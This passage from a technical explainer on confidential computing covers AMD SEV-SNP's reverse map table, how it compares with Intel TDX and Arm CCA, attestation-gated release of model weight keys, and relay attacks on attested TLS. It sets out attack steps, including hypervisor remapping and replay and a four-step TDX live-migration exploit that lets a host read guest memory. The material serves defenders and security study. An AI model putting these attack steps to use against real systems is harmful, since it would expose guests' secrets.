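2. The hypervisor picks an unused physical page, 800,000, and runs RMPUPDATE on it, naming ASID 15 and guest page 1,000. The new entry has no validated mark.
3. The hypervisor edits the nested page tables so that guest page 1,000 leads to physical page 800,000.
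4. The guest reads page 1,000. The processor finds the right owner, the right address and the right size in the entry for page 800,000, but no validated mark.
5. The processor raises an exception inside the guest, with an error code meaning that the page is not validated. The guest's kernel has already accepted page 1,000, so the hypervisor must have changed the page behind it. The kernel can shut the guest down before it reads any false data.

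A replay attempt ends the same way. To put old ciphertext back in page 700,000, the hypervisor has to own the page, so it first runs RMPUPDATE to take it from the guest. It then writes the old ciphertext and runs RMPUPDATE again to return the page to the same guest address. The old contents would decrypt correctly, but RMPUPDATE has cleared the validated mark, so the guest gets an exception when it next uses the page.

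### Why a guest must not accept the same address twice

These defences fail if the guest's kernel responds to the exception by running PVALIDATE again. In the remapping example, physical pages 700,000 and 800,000 would then both have valid entries for guest page 1,000. The hypervisor could switch between them by editing the nested page tables, and every check would pass. The guest might write a new value to one page and then read an old value from the other.

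The hardware does not enforce this rule. AMD suggests that a guest either accept all its memory at boot and refuse any more, or keep a record of every address it has accepted. The exception is when the server adds or removes memory while the guest is running. A guest giving up memory can clear the mark itself with PVALIDATE.

A guest that accepts memory gradually can start sooner, but it has to keep an accurate record of which memory it has accepted. Kalra and Roth listed patches for delayed acceptance among the work under way in 2022. The developer in the example relies partly on the guest's kernel for protection, because a kernel that mishandled this one exception would let the customer remap and replay the guest's memory.

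### One guest page, one physical page

If the guest follows the rule, the mapping between its pages and physical pages is one-to-one. To be usable at a given guest address, a physical page must have an RMP entry that lists this guest and that address and is marked as validated.

Each entry in the reverse map table holds only one guest address, so physical page s can't serve two guest pages at once. Only the guest can mark a physical page as accepted for guest address g, and it does so once. The hypervisor can clear that mark but can't set it on another page, so no other physical page can replace s at g. The hypervisor also can't write to s while it is in use, so the guest's next read from g returns what the guest last wrote.

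AMD calls this mapping injective, which is more accurate than Asad and colleagues' term, bijective. A bijective mapping would pair every page on each side with a page on the other, but much of the server's physical memory may belong to the hypervisor or to other guests.

Only the secure processor can change which physical page serves an address without the guest noticing, for instance when it moves a page. AMD trusts it to keep the contents the same. The RMP has no checksum of a page's contents, so it can't detect changes that someone makes directly to the memory modules or to the traffic on the memory bus.

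### How large the table is

Each entry takes up 16 bytes and covers a 4 KB page, so the table needs 1/256 of the memory it covers. For one tebibyte (TiB), or 2^40 bytes:

2^40 ÷ 2^12 = 2^28 entries

2^28 × 2^4 bytes = 2^32 bytes = 4 GiB

The processor uses another 16 KB at the start of the table for its own bookkeeping. The entries for the one-terabyte model's pages alone take up about 3.9 GB. Schlüter and Shinde report that cloud servers commonly have between 1 and 4 TiB of memory, which means a table of up to 16 GiB.

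The server's BIOS reserves memory for the reverse map table at startup. Any memory the table doesn't cover permanently counts as the hypervisor's, so a guest can't use it for private pages. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Linux enables SEV-SNP only if the table covers all of the server's memory.

The original design keeps the table in one continuous block. This is inefficient on a server with several processors, each with its own attached memory, because a processor takes longer to reach memory attached to another processor. Newer chips can divide the table into segments and keep each segment next to the memory it describes. If each segment covers 64 GiB of memory, for example, its entries take up 256 MiB. A separate 4 KB index records the locations of up to 512 segments.

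### Privilege levels inside the guest

The permissions in each RMP entry let a guest protect some of its own software from the rest. AMD calls this feature virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs). There are up to four levels, from 0 (the most privileged) to 3. They are separate from the usual division between an operating system's kernel and its applications.

For each level, the entry records whether software may read the page, write to it, run it as application code, or run it as kernel code. When the hypervisor assigns a page, level 0 gets full permission and the other levels get none. Software can then use the RMPADJUST instruction to grant permissions to less privileged levels. It can't grant permissions that its own level lacks or change its own level's permissions.

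Asad and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a small program called a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) runs at level 0 and the guest's operating system runs at level 2. The SVSM can hold secrets that the operating system can't read, even if an attacker has taken over the guest's kernel. PVALIDATE works only at level 0, so the operating system has to send the SVSM a request to accept pages, and the SVSM can reject a request that breaks the acceptance rule. The SVSM can also handle the work specific to SEV-SNP for an older operating system that doesn't support it.

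Many guests run the whole operating system at level 0 without an SVSM. This is simpler, but an attacker who takes over the kernel also controls page acceptance. With an SVSM, the developer in the example could keep the weight key at level 0 to limit what a bug in the operating system would expose. The plaintext weights are harder to isolate because the software that runs the model needs to read them constantly.

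AMD is still adding to this part of the design. AMD (2026) describes a new bit in each private page's entry that shows whether the guest has written to the page since software at level 0 last marked it clean.

### Access by devices

Network cards and disks can write to memory without going through the processor's cores, so checks in the cores alone would not catch those writes. With only those checks, the hypervisor could, for example, instruct a network card to write incoming data over physical page 700,000.

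On a server with SEV-SNP, the IOMMU, which translates the addresses devices use, also checks the RMP at the end of each translation. It blocks a device from writing to a guest's private page and allows transfers to pages that the hypervisor owns, including those that guests share. Devices therefore need bounce buffers unless they support Trusted I/O.

### What the checks cost and what they leak

The processor caches recently used RMP entries because looking one up in main memory on every access would be very slow. AMD's white paper mentions the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations, but gives few details about the caching.

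In *A Close Look at RMP Entry Caching and Its Security Implications*, Bagia, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025) reverse engineered three generations of AMD chips, from Zen 3 to Zen 5, and found that the processor keeps RMP entries in the TLB and in the first- and second-level data caches. On Zen 5, the caching depends on the type of access.

They also found that every change to the RMP clears the TLB on all the chip's cores. This is good for security because no core can keep using the result of an outdated check. But each core then has to translate its addresses again, so a hypervisor that constantly reassigned pages would slow the whole server. The guest in the example avoids most of this slowdown because it can receive its memory once, in large pages, and keep it.

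The caching also leaks some information. An entry's position in the table depends on the number of the physical page it describes, so where the entry sits in the cache can reveal part of that number. Bagia and colleagues showed that an ordinary program could learn six bits of the physical page number of any of its own pages in 2.5 microseconds. The method succeeded 97% of the time on Zen 4 and 99% of the time on Zen 3 and Zen 5.

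Six bits narrow the possible locations of a page by a factor of 64. Operating systems normally hide physical addresses from programs, because knowing them can help with other attacks. The leak does not expose the page's contents, though, and it would give the customer in the example nothing new, because their hypervisor chose the physical pages.

AMD (2026) also describes RMPOPT, a feature that lets a core skip some RMP checks. Each core keeps one bit for every gigabyte of memory, showing whether the hypervisor owns that whole gigabyte. If it does, the core can skip the check when the hypervisor or an ordinary guest writes there. The processor clears the bit automatically when RMPUPDATE changes an entry in that region. An SEV-SNP guest's accesses to its own private memory still go through every check.

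### What protects the table

An attacker who could write to the RMP could approve any mapping and defeat all these checks. The RMP therefore needs protection itself, a problem Schlüter and Shinde describe as "who protects the protector?" The table is too large to fit on the processor chip, so it has to be stored in the same memory modules as everything else.

AMD uses the table's own entries to protect it. The RMP is stored in physical pages, and the RMP entries for those pages mark them as closed to ordinary writes. For one tebibyte of memory, the 4 GiB table fills about a million pages. The entries for those pages take up 16 MiB of the table, and the pages that hold them have entries too. This continues until the last few entries protect the page that they are stored in. Only the secure processor and special instructions such as RMPUPDATE can bypass these checks, and the processor limits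 what each instruction may change.

This works only once the table has correct entries. While the secure processor first fills in the table, other barriers have to keep the main cores from writing to its memory. Schlüter and Shinde found a gap in those barriers on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips.

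## How do Intel and Arm solve the same problem?

AMD lets the hypervisor edit a guest's nested page tables, then has the processor check the result against the RMP. With Intel and Arm, a trusted program rather than the hypervisor edits the tables that map a guest's private memory, and the hypervisor must request each change from it.

Intel's design is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). A developer who uses either has to trust a substantial piece of software that has no counterpart in AMD's design, SEV-SNP. Asad and colleagues write that TDX and CCA differ from SEV-SNP mostly in naming and in details of the firmware interface, which understates the difference.

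### Intel's module

Intel writes and signs its trusted program, the TDX module. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that the module runs in the processor's Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), from memory that the BIOS reserves at startup. The processor blocks all other software and devices from this memory. Guests run in a less privileged part of SEAM, and the hypervisor runs outside it. To create or run a guest, the hypervisor calls the module with the SEAMCALL instruction. When a guest stops, control goes to the module first, so the module can protect the guest's registers before the hypervisor runs.

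An untrusted host installs the module, so several checks come first. MCHECK, a component of Intel's processor microcode, verifies that the BIOS has configured the hardware safely. A first loader then verifies a second one, which verifies and installs the module.

Each guest has a key identifier, the counterpart of AMD's ASID. The hypervisor chooses the number, and the module sets up a random key for it in the memory encryption hardware. *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) explains that the processor reserves a range of identifiers for TDX and doesn't let software outside SEAM use them, so the hypervisor can't request memory under a guest's key.

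If the hypervisor uses one of its own key identifiers to read a guest's private memory, it gets a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext. TDX therefore has a built-in equivalent of ciphertext hiding, which AMD offers as an option on its newest chips.

### Who owns each page

Suppose the customer's server has an Intel chip and the running guest needs more memory. Adding a page takes four steps:

1. The hypervisor asks the module to map the guest's page 1,000 to physical page 700,000.
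2. The module looks up page 700,000 in its ownership table and rejects the request unless the page is free.
3. The module records the new owner and adds the mapping to the guest's secure page tables, marked as pending.
4. The guest accepts the page and can then use it.

The ownership table is the Physical Address Metadata Table (PAMT). According to Intel's module specification, each entry records a page's type and which guest owns it. The entry also helps the module make sure that no core is still using an old address translation when the page changes owner.

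Unlike an RMP entry, the PAMT entry in Intel's specification has no field for the guest address. The module doesn't need one because it controls the secure page tables. It uses the PAMT when a page changes owner, whereas AMD's processor applies the RMP's rules to every access a guest makes to its private memory.

An SEV-SNP guest has to avoid accepting the same address twice. Kollenda points out in *General overview of AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX* that TDX does not depend on the guest for this, because the TDX module keeps each mapping unique. For example, the secure page tables have only one entry for guest page 1,000, so two physical pages can't both be valid there. The developer doesn't have to prevent double acceptance in the guest's kernel, but relies on the module's code to do so.

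The PAMT's entries for 4 KB pages are 16 bytes each, so they take up 4 GiB per tebibyte of memory, the same as AMD's table. Newer versions of the module can allocate these entries only where a guest uses 4 KB pages. The one-terabyte model would fit in 2 MB pages, so the server would need few entries for 4 KB pages.

### Two integrity modes

The processor keeps an ownership bit for every cache line, a 64-byte piece of memory. Writing under a guest's key identifier sets the bit to 1, and writing under one of the hypervisor's identifiers sets it to 0. Unlike AMD's RMP, TDX doesn't stop the hypervisor from overwriting a guest's memory. But when the guest next reads the line, the processor finds that the bit is 0 and reports an error, and the module shuts the guest down. The customer could crash the developer's guest this way but couldn't make it use false data.

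Intel calls this protection logical integrity. On some chips, the server's operator can choose cryptographic integrity, which adds a short message authentication code to each line. The processor computes the code from the ciphertext, an address-dependent value, the ownership bit and a secret key. It checks the code whenever it reads the line.

Intel's 2026 paper gives the code's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. An earlier Intel white paper says 28, as do Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, a review that Google carried out with Intel. With 28 bits, the chance that a random forgery passes is:

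2^−28 = 1/268,435,456 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−9

That would be weak protection if an attacker could guess freely, but each wrong guess shuts down the guest when it reads the line. At one restart a minute, an attacker would need about 510 years on average to succeed with one forgery. Even then, the altered ciphertext would decrypt to junk that the attacker can't choose.

The code matters most against Rowhammer, an attack that accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Under logical integrity, a flipped bit in the ciphertext leaves the ownership bit at 1, so the ownership check passes and 16 bytes decrypt to junk. Aktas and colleagues identified secure page table entries as a promising target, because an attacker who corrupted one in the right way could eventually take over the module. They concluded that ordinary error-correcting memory is a sufficient defence, as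 long as the host can't switch it off. A drawback of cryptographic integrity is that its codes take up space that the memory would otherwise use for error correction.

Neither mode guarantees freshness against someone who can write directly to the memory modules. The authentication code shows that a line's ciphertext belongs at its address, but not that it is the latest, because the code includes no version number. An attacker who records a line's ciphertext, ownership bit and code can later restore all three, and every check will pass. To detect this, the processor would need a version number for each line, stored or verified so that the attacker can't roll it back. The one-terabyte model alone covers about 15.6 billion lines, far too many for their version numbers to fit on the chip. Host software can't carry out this attack, because its writes clear the ownership bit.

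Intel's paper acknowledges these limits. For both modes, it lists protection against replay by software but not by physical attack. It also rates confidentiality against physical attackers as only partial, because TDX's encryption repeats ciphertext as AMD's does.

### Arm's realms

Arm calls a confidential VM a realm. The processor divides physical memory among four "worlds". The hypervisor and ordinary guests use the Normal world, and realms use the Realm world. The Secure world belongs to TrustZone, Arm's older isolation technology, and the Root world belongs to the most privileged firmware, called the monitor.

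The granule protection table records which world each granule (Arm's term for a page of physical memory) belongs to. The processor checks this table after translating an address and blocks any access from the wrong world. A hypervisor that tries to read or write a realm's memory gets a fault.

On Arm, a program called the realm management monitor (RMM) does much the same job as Intel's module. To give a page to a realm, the hypervisor sends a request to the RMM, which has the Root-world monitor move the page to the Realm world. The RMM then adds the page to that realm's page tables. The hardware check against the granule protection table keeps the hypervisor out, but the table doesn't record which realm owns a page, so realms rely on the RMM to stop them from accessing each other's pages.

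Encryption follows the same division, so in the basic design all realms can share one memory key. An optional extension called Memory Encryption Contexts gives each realm its own key, which limits the damage if the RMM mixes up two realms' pages.

Arm's design has taken longer to reach servers. Realms are an optional feature of the Armv9 architecture, so a recent Arm chip may not support them. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its Cobalt 200 server processor implements CCA. A developer considering an Arm server would need to confirm that the chip supports realms and the firmware enables them.

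| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects the memory key | ASID | Key identifier | The world, or the individual realm with the optional extension |
| Who edits the page tables for private memory | Hypervisor | TDX module | RMM |
| What records page ownership | RMP | PAMT, plus an ownership bit for each cache line | Granule protection table for the world, RMM's records for the realm |
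| What happens if the host overwrites guest memory | The processor blocks the write | The guest shuts down when it next reads the line | The processor blocks the write |
| What must be trusted besides the processor hardware | Secure-processor firmware | Microcode, loaders, TDX module and the software that signs attestation reports | Monitor firmware, RMM and the component that signs attestation reports |

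### What reviewers found in the TDX module

Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module and its loaders. Google and Microsoft have each reviewed it with Intel's help.

Aktas and colleagues examined version 1.0 over nine months. They considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 security issues. The most serious was in the first loader, which mishandled interrupts as it finished, so untrusted code could run with the loader's privileges and compromise every guest. Intel fixed the flaws before the production release.

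The later reviews covered version 1.5, which added many flaws through live migration, the ability to move a running guest to another server. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's central guarantees. In one attack, a malicious host starts to migrate a guest of its own. It decrypts the guest's records in transit, replaces the launch measurements with those of a legitimate guest, and loads the altered records back. The module then issues a valid attestation report for the impostor. In the running example, the customer could have used this report to get the weight key from the developer. The impostor could even pose as a guest with migration disabled.

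Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, describe Google's second review, which found five more vulnerabilities. Four could leak the module's own confidential memory, and one let the host take over a guest completely:

1. The module loads an incoming guest's settings in pieces and pauses between them if an interrupt arrives. The attacker floods the processor with interrupts to force a pause.
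2. During the pause, the attacker calls the function that sets up a new guest, with debugging switched on and another setting deliberately invalid.
3. The function switches on debugging, then reaches the invalid setting and returns an error without switching debugging off again.
4. The module resumes loading without rechecking the earlier settings. The host may read a debuggable guest's memory, so the attacker can now read everything.

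The source and the destination can be the same machine, so the customer would need only one server. The attack works only on guests that allow migration. The attestation report shows this setting, so the developer could have avoided the attack by refusing to release the weight key to such a guest.

Intel has since fixed all five, but in August Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced new TDX vulnerabilities that could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt guest memory. Google had already updated its own servers. Intel (2026) issued an advisory on high-severity TDX module vulnerabilities the same day.

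### Hardware or software?

These reviews found flaws in Intel's code, but outsiders could find them because they could read the code, and Intel could fix them without making new chips. AMD builds more of its checks into circuits and secure-processor firmware. Circuits are much harder for outsiders to inspect or for AMD to change after sale. A design that is easier to inspect will tend to have more known flaws, so we can't conclude from the number of published flaws that TDX is less secure than SEV-SNP.

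AI tools make readable code more valuable to reviewers, but attackers can use them to search the same code. Swidowski and colleagues had Google's Gemini model search 97 of the module's functions for a kind of speculative-execution flaw, in which the processor briefly runs code past a safety check. The search took about five hours and produced about 200 reports, which the team narrowed to 16 plausible cases after three days of sorting. Intel had already fixed nine of these and acknowledged five as new.

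The source code for Intel's MCHECK was unavailable for both Google reviews, though Aktas and colleagues warned that a flaw in MCHECK could compromise everything that loads after it.

Version 1.5 of the module added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, mostly for features that the developer in the example doesn't need. Microsoft's attestation forgery shows that an unused feature can still be dangerous. Swidowski and colleagues recommend switches that turn features off for the whole server and appear in the attestation report. A serious bug in the module can expose every guest on the server, because the module can read all of their memory, whereas a bug in AMD's hypervisor doesn't expose guests this way.

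*x86/virt/tdx* (Gao, 2026) documents how Linux replaces the module while guests are paused, but easy updates help only if someone installs them. A public cloud provider has good reason to update promptly, whereas the customer in the example might prefer to keep a version with a known flaw. The developer should therefore set a minimum version and withhold the weight key from any server that reports an older one.

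## How does a guest prove what it is before it receives a key?

Memory encryption and the page checks help the developer only if they are switched on and the guest runs the software the developer chose. The customer's hypervisor starts the guest, so before releasing the weight key, the developer needs evidence the hypervisor can't forge. On an AMD server, the secure processor hashes the guest's initial contents during launch and later signs a report that includes the hash.

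### The launch measurement

The hypervisor passes the guest's first pages to the secure processor one at a time, and the secure processor adds each page to a running hash:

D_i = SHA-384(D_{i−1} ‖ SHA-384(contents) ‖ address ‖ type ‖ permissions)

SHA-384 turns any input into 48 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. The symbol ‖ joins values end to end. D_{i−1} is the hash after the previous page, the address is the page's place in the guest's memory, and the permissions are those of each privilege level. The final value is the launch measurement, which Asad and colleagues explain will differ if one byte changes, a page moves or the pages load in a different order.

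For a typical Linux guest, the measurement covers the startup firmware, the kernel and its command line, the small file system that Linux uses while booting, and the initial register values. The secure processor leaves out the contents of some pages, including the page where it puts the random keys for communicating with the guest. Hashing those keys would change the measurement at every launch, so the developer could not predict it.

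The measurement also leaves out everything the guest loads after launch, such as the one-terabyte model file and any programs on an ordinary disk. A developer can extend the protection to a disk by putting a hash of the whole disk in the measured command line. The measured kernel then checks each block against that hash when it reads the disk.

Developers can easily overlook this limit. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes running several containers (packaged programs) inside one confidential VM. The containers start after launch, so they all have the same launch measurement. If a key broker checked only that measurement, one container could fetch another's secrets. The developer in the example can avoid the problem by putting all the software that runs the model in one measured image.

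### The report and its signature

A running guest can request an attestation report from the secure processor at any time. The request goes through an encrypted channel that the hypervisor can't read or alter, and it includes 64 bytes of the guest's choice, called the report data. The secure processor copies these bytes into the report without interpreting them.

AMD's secure processor signs the attestation report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from a secret in the chip and the versions of the firmware. The key therefore differs from chip to chip and changes with each firmware update. Someone who learns the key for an old version can't calculate the key for a new one unless they also extract the chip's secret, as researchers have done on third-generation EPYC chips.

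AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each VCEK. A verifier downloads the certificates from AMD, follows the chain to the root and checks them against AMD's list of revoked certificates. Asad and colleagues advise the verifier to keep its own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.

A valid signature shows only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. A hypervisor could get an equally valid signature for a guest with debugging switched on, so the developer also has to check the contents:

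| Field | What the developer should require |
|---|---|
| Launch measurement | The value calculated in advance from the approved image |
| Debug permission | Off, because debugging lets the host read guest memory |
| Page moves | Forbidden, to block the active ciphertext attack |
| Ciphertext hiding | Required by the guest's policy and active on the server |
| Memory alias check | Completed at startup, to detect different addresses that lead to the same memory |
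| Firmware version | At or above the developer's minimum |
| Active mitigations | Fixes for known vulnerabilities switched on |
| Privilege level | The level at which the approved software runs |
| Chip identifier | The customer's registered server |
| Report data | The value expected for this exchange |

The attestation report contains several firmware versions. The current version is the one running now, and the reported version is the one that the secure processor used to derive the signing key. After an update, the reported version can lag behind the current one while AMD issues new certificates. The server cannot roll back to firmware older than the committed version. A hypervisor can still return to an older version above that limit, so the developer should set its own minimum for the reported version.

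Intel's TDX needs an extra step because only software on the same machine can check the TDX module's report. The module hashes the guest's initial pages and produces the report. Another Intel program, the quoting enclave, then checks it and signs a version called a quote, which outsiders can verify through a certificate chain that ends at Intel. The quote includes the module's version, the guest's debug setting and 64 bytes of the guest's choice. Four extra registers let the guest record software it loads after launch. A key broker can support both vendors' formats. For example, *TrustMee* (2026) includes components that verify SEV-SNP and TDX evidence for Trustee, an attestation framework.

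### Releasing the weight key

In the example, the developer encrypts the model file under the weight key and sends the file to the customer. The developer also runs a key broker, which holds the weight key and a policy listing the required report fields. The customer starts the guest, and the exchange runs as follows:

1. The guest asks the broker for the weight key.
2. The broker replies with a challenge n, a random number that it has never used before.
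3. The guest generates a fresh transport key pair in its private memory, with public key T and private key t. It requests a report whose report data is SHA-512(n ‖ T), which is exactly 64 bytes long.
4. The guest sends the report and T to the broker.
5. The broker recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and certificates, and compares the report with its policy.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weight key so that only t can open it, and sends the result.
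7. The guest recovers the weight key, deletes t, and decrypts the model into private pages.

The customer's hypervisor carries all these messages and can read, change or drop them. Dropping them only stops the model from running. The broker's checks block the more useful attacks:

| Check | Attack that it prevents |
|---|---|
| The signature leads to AMD's root key | The customer writes a false report in software |
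| The measurement matches the approved image | The customer starts a guest that copies the weights to disk |
| The report contains the challenge n | The customer reuses an old report after learning that guest's private transport key |
| The report contains the public key T | The customer sends a genuine guest's report with a transport key of their own |
| The chip identifier matches the registered server | The customer signs with a key extracted from another AMD chip |

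The guest must also verify that it is talking to the developer's broker. Without this check, the customer could pose as the broker and make the guest load a different model, though this would not reveal the developer's weights. To prevent this, the developer can put the broker's public key in the measured image and have the broker sign its messages.

The last attack in the table is a form of diversion. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) describes an attacker who has the attestation key of any one machine in the world and redirects a connection to that machine. Checking the chip identifier blocks this only if the developer knows which identifiers are legitimate. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving that a machine belongs to a particular organisation, and assumes that physical attacks are infeasible there. That would suit a developer using a reputable cloud, but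 the customer in the example owns the machine and could be the attacker.

### What a measurement does not prove

Attestation does not check whether the approved software is safe. If that software has a debugging command that writes the weights to a shared page, the guest will still pass every check and the customer can use the command. An attacker might also exploit a bug after the broker has released the key, and the earlier report would not reveal the attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's advice that, for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, the code should be specified in advance, audited and signed. The auditors must establish that the code doesn't leak the weights and uses them only as the model's work requires.

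The report also can't show that the guest's transport key is hard to guess. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 chips, which could return poorly randomised numbers while signalling success. A guest that relied on those numbers alone might create a guessable key, and the secure processor would still sign a report containing that key.

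Reproducible builds let an auditor check that the approved launch measurement matches the source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets the same program, byte for byte. The auditor can then calculate the expected measurement from the source and compare it with the developer's approved value. Even a different timestamp in one file would break the match. A match shows that the program came from the source the auditor read, but the auditor may still have missed a fault.

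The customer can benefit too, because the developer's software handles the customer's prompts. If the developer keeps its source code private, the customer can rely on an independent auditor or on a public log, an append-only list of the measurements that the developer approves. When guests and users accept only logged measurements, the developer can't give one customer a special version without leaving a record. Someone still has to examine the entries, and they may discover a bad version only after it has leaked the weights.

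### Relay attacks on attested TLS

Many products combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. This combination, called attested TLS, is meant to ensure that everything a client sends over the connection reaches an attested guest.

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client sends a public value g^x and the server sends g^y, where x and y are fresh secrets. Both sides can calculate g^xy and derive encryption keys from it, but an eavesdropper can't. The server also signs the exchange with a private key that matches its certificate.

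Some designs put the attestation report inside the TLS handshake. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) did this for Intel's older SGX technology by putting the report in the server's certificate. It also warned of relay attacks, in which an attacker passes off another machine's report as their own.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for such attacks with ProVerif, a program that analyses mathematical models of protocols. They tested seven values that a server could put in its report data:

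| | Value in the report data | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce, a random number in its first message | Meta's original design |
| 2 | A separate attestation challenge from the client | |
| 3 | An early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | Attestation challenge and early exporter | |
| 6 | Attestation challenge and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
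| 7 | Attestation challenge, server's public key and early exporter | An early draft internet standard |

Secure binding requires that the client accept a report only if its connection has the same secret as the connection for which the guest issued the report. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that relay attacks were possible for all seven values tested, which included g^xy, the keys that protect the handshake, and the keys that protect the data afterwards. The designs analysed failed even for g^xy, the weakest level of binding.

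With only a nonce in the report, an attacker can forward the client's nonce to a genuine guest, get back a valid report, and present it in their own connection to the client. Nothing in the report ties it to the guest's connection, so the client accepts it and sends its secrets to the attacker.

If the report also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. With it, they can forward the report, choose their own g^y and sign the handshake as the guest would. The key might leak through a software flaw, or an outside service might have supplied it to the guest.

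The vendor of Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, accepted the finding but stressed this condition. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina argue in *TLS and TEEs* that an attacker must first break the guest's memory isolation and then intercept the connection. They concede that their protocol's security depends entirely on keeping one key secret. *TEE Anchor* calls binding the server's certificate robust, but that is true only under the same condition.

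The broker exchange above also depends on this condition, because its report data combines a challenge and a public key, as in the sixth design. An attacker who learned t in time could open the message containing the weight key. But anyone able to read keys from the guest's memory could probably take the weight key after it arrived, so the relay flaw adds little to that attacker's chances of stealing the weights. The flaw is more dangerous when a client sends valuable data over many connections and relies on attestation to identify the other end.

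### The response

The researchers first told a vendor in October 2025. The resulting vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, appeared in March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both SEV-SNP and TDX. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) scores the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and lists the attack as highly complex and requiring local access.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues note that this score is higher than those of several attacks on confidential computing hardware, and they call attested TLS one of the weakest links. The comparison is shaky because the bus attack TEE.Fail has no score.

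Other vendors followed over the summer. The Consortium's project closed its code repository in July, and the writers of one affected draft standard withdrew it the next day. Edgeless Systems published an advisory later that month. The vendor Privasys abandoned attestation inside the handshake in September. That month, the researchers still counted Edgeless's Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. According to Sardar, its reviewers had not used formal methods.

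Later advisories described simpler mistakes. One flaw, with a severity score of 9.1, meant that Cocos AI could accept an AMD report with empty or missing report data, which removed the binding altogether.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the research broke one way of attaching attestation to a connection and left the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the researchers' evidence supports this distinction. They used ProVerif to find faults in the protocols, and the attacks don't require forging a report.

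The researchers favour attestation after the handshake. The guest includes in its report a value derived from the connection's secret keys, and the client checks it against its own copy. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the guest, so the values differ. The developer could run the broker exchange this way and include the value in the hash with n and T. An attacker who learned t would then also need the connection's keys to obtain the sealed weight key.

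*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different repair, in which the report includes a hash of the server's fresh Diffie-Hellman public value, g^y. The guest must first confirm that g^y belongs to one of its own active connections. Sardar and colleagues hold that a binding needs a shared secret, and g^y is public. The proposal relies instead on the fact that only the guest knows y.

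The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has formed a working group on attested TLS. The group's charter forbids changes to TLS's existing messages and calls for formal analysis alongside design. The group has not chosen an approach. IETF (2026) slides from March present the researchers' proposal for attestation after the handshake, while *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) continues to develop attestation during the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say the binding in Sheffer's draft is still open to relay attacks.

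As of July 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on post-handshake attestation, but work on a formal proof was under way. The approach also leaves a gap between opening the connection and checking the report. In the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT* meeting, Paul Wouters asks how to stop an application from using the connection during that gap. The developer's broker can avoid the problem by withholding the weight key until every check has passed.

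## Who can revoke access, and when does it take effect?

Suppose the developer's key broker releases the weight key at 12:00, and at 12:05 the developer learns that the customer has broken the contract. The developer now wants to stop the guest. There are four ways to withdraw access, and different parties control them.

| What someone withdraws | Who can do it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
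| A memory page | The guest, for pages it shares with the host; the hypervisor, for any page the guest uses | At the next access to the page |
| The guest's memory key | The hypervisor, through the secure processor | When the secure processor completes the command |
| The weight key | The developer, through the key broker | When the guest next needs the broker's permission |
| Trust in a chip, firmware version or certificate | Whoever sets the broker's policy; AMD, for its own certificates | When a verifier next checks an attestation report |

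The customer's hypervisor can stop a running guest within moments. The developer can revoke access only by refusing a later request from the guest, so how soon revocation takes effect depends on when the guest next has to make one.

### Taking back a page

A guest that has finished with a shared buffer can make the page private again. It stops using the buffer and asks the hypervisor to convert the page. The hypervisor assigns the page to the guest with RMPUPDATE, and the guest accepts it with PVALIDATE. From then on, the RMP blocks writes to the page by the host and its devices. If the hypervisor refuses the request, the guest can't use the page as private memory, but it has already stopped putting data there.

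When a guest stops sharing a memory page with the host, the page's old contents don't carry over. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the processor may encrypt shared memory under the hypervisor's key, so a guest reading the page with its own key would get meaningless data and has to write the page again. The host can also keep any data it copied while the page was shared.

The hypervisor can also take pages back from the guest without the guest's consent. If it runs RMPUPDATE on physical page 700,000, the guest loses 4,096 of its trillion weights, and the hypervisor gets a page of ciphertext. The next time the guest tries to read those weights, the processor detects that the guest no longer owns the page and stops the guest.

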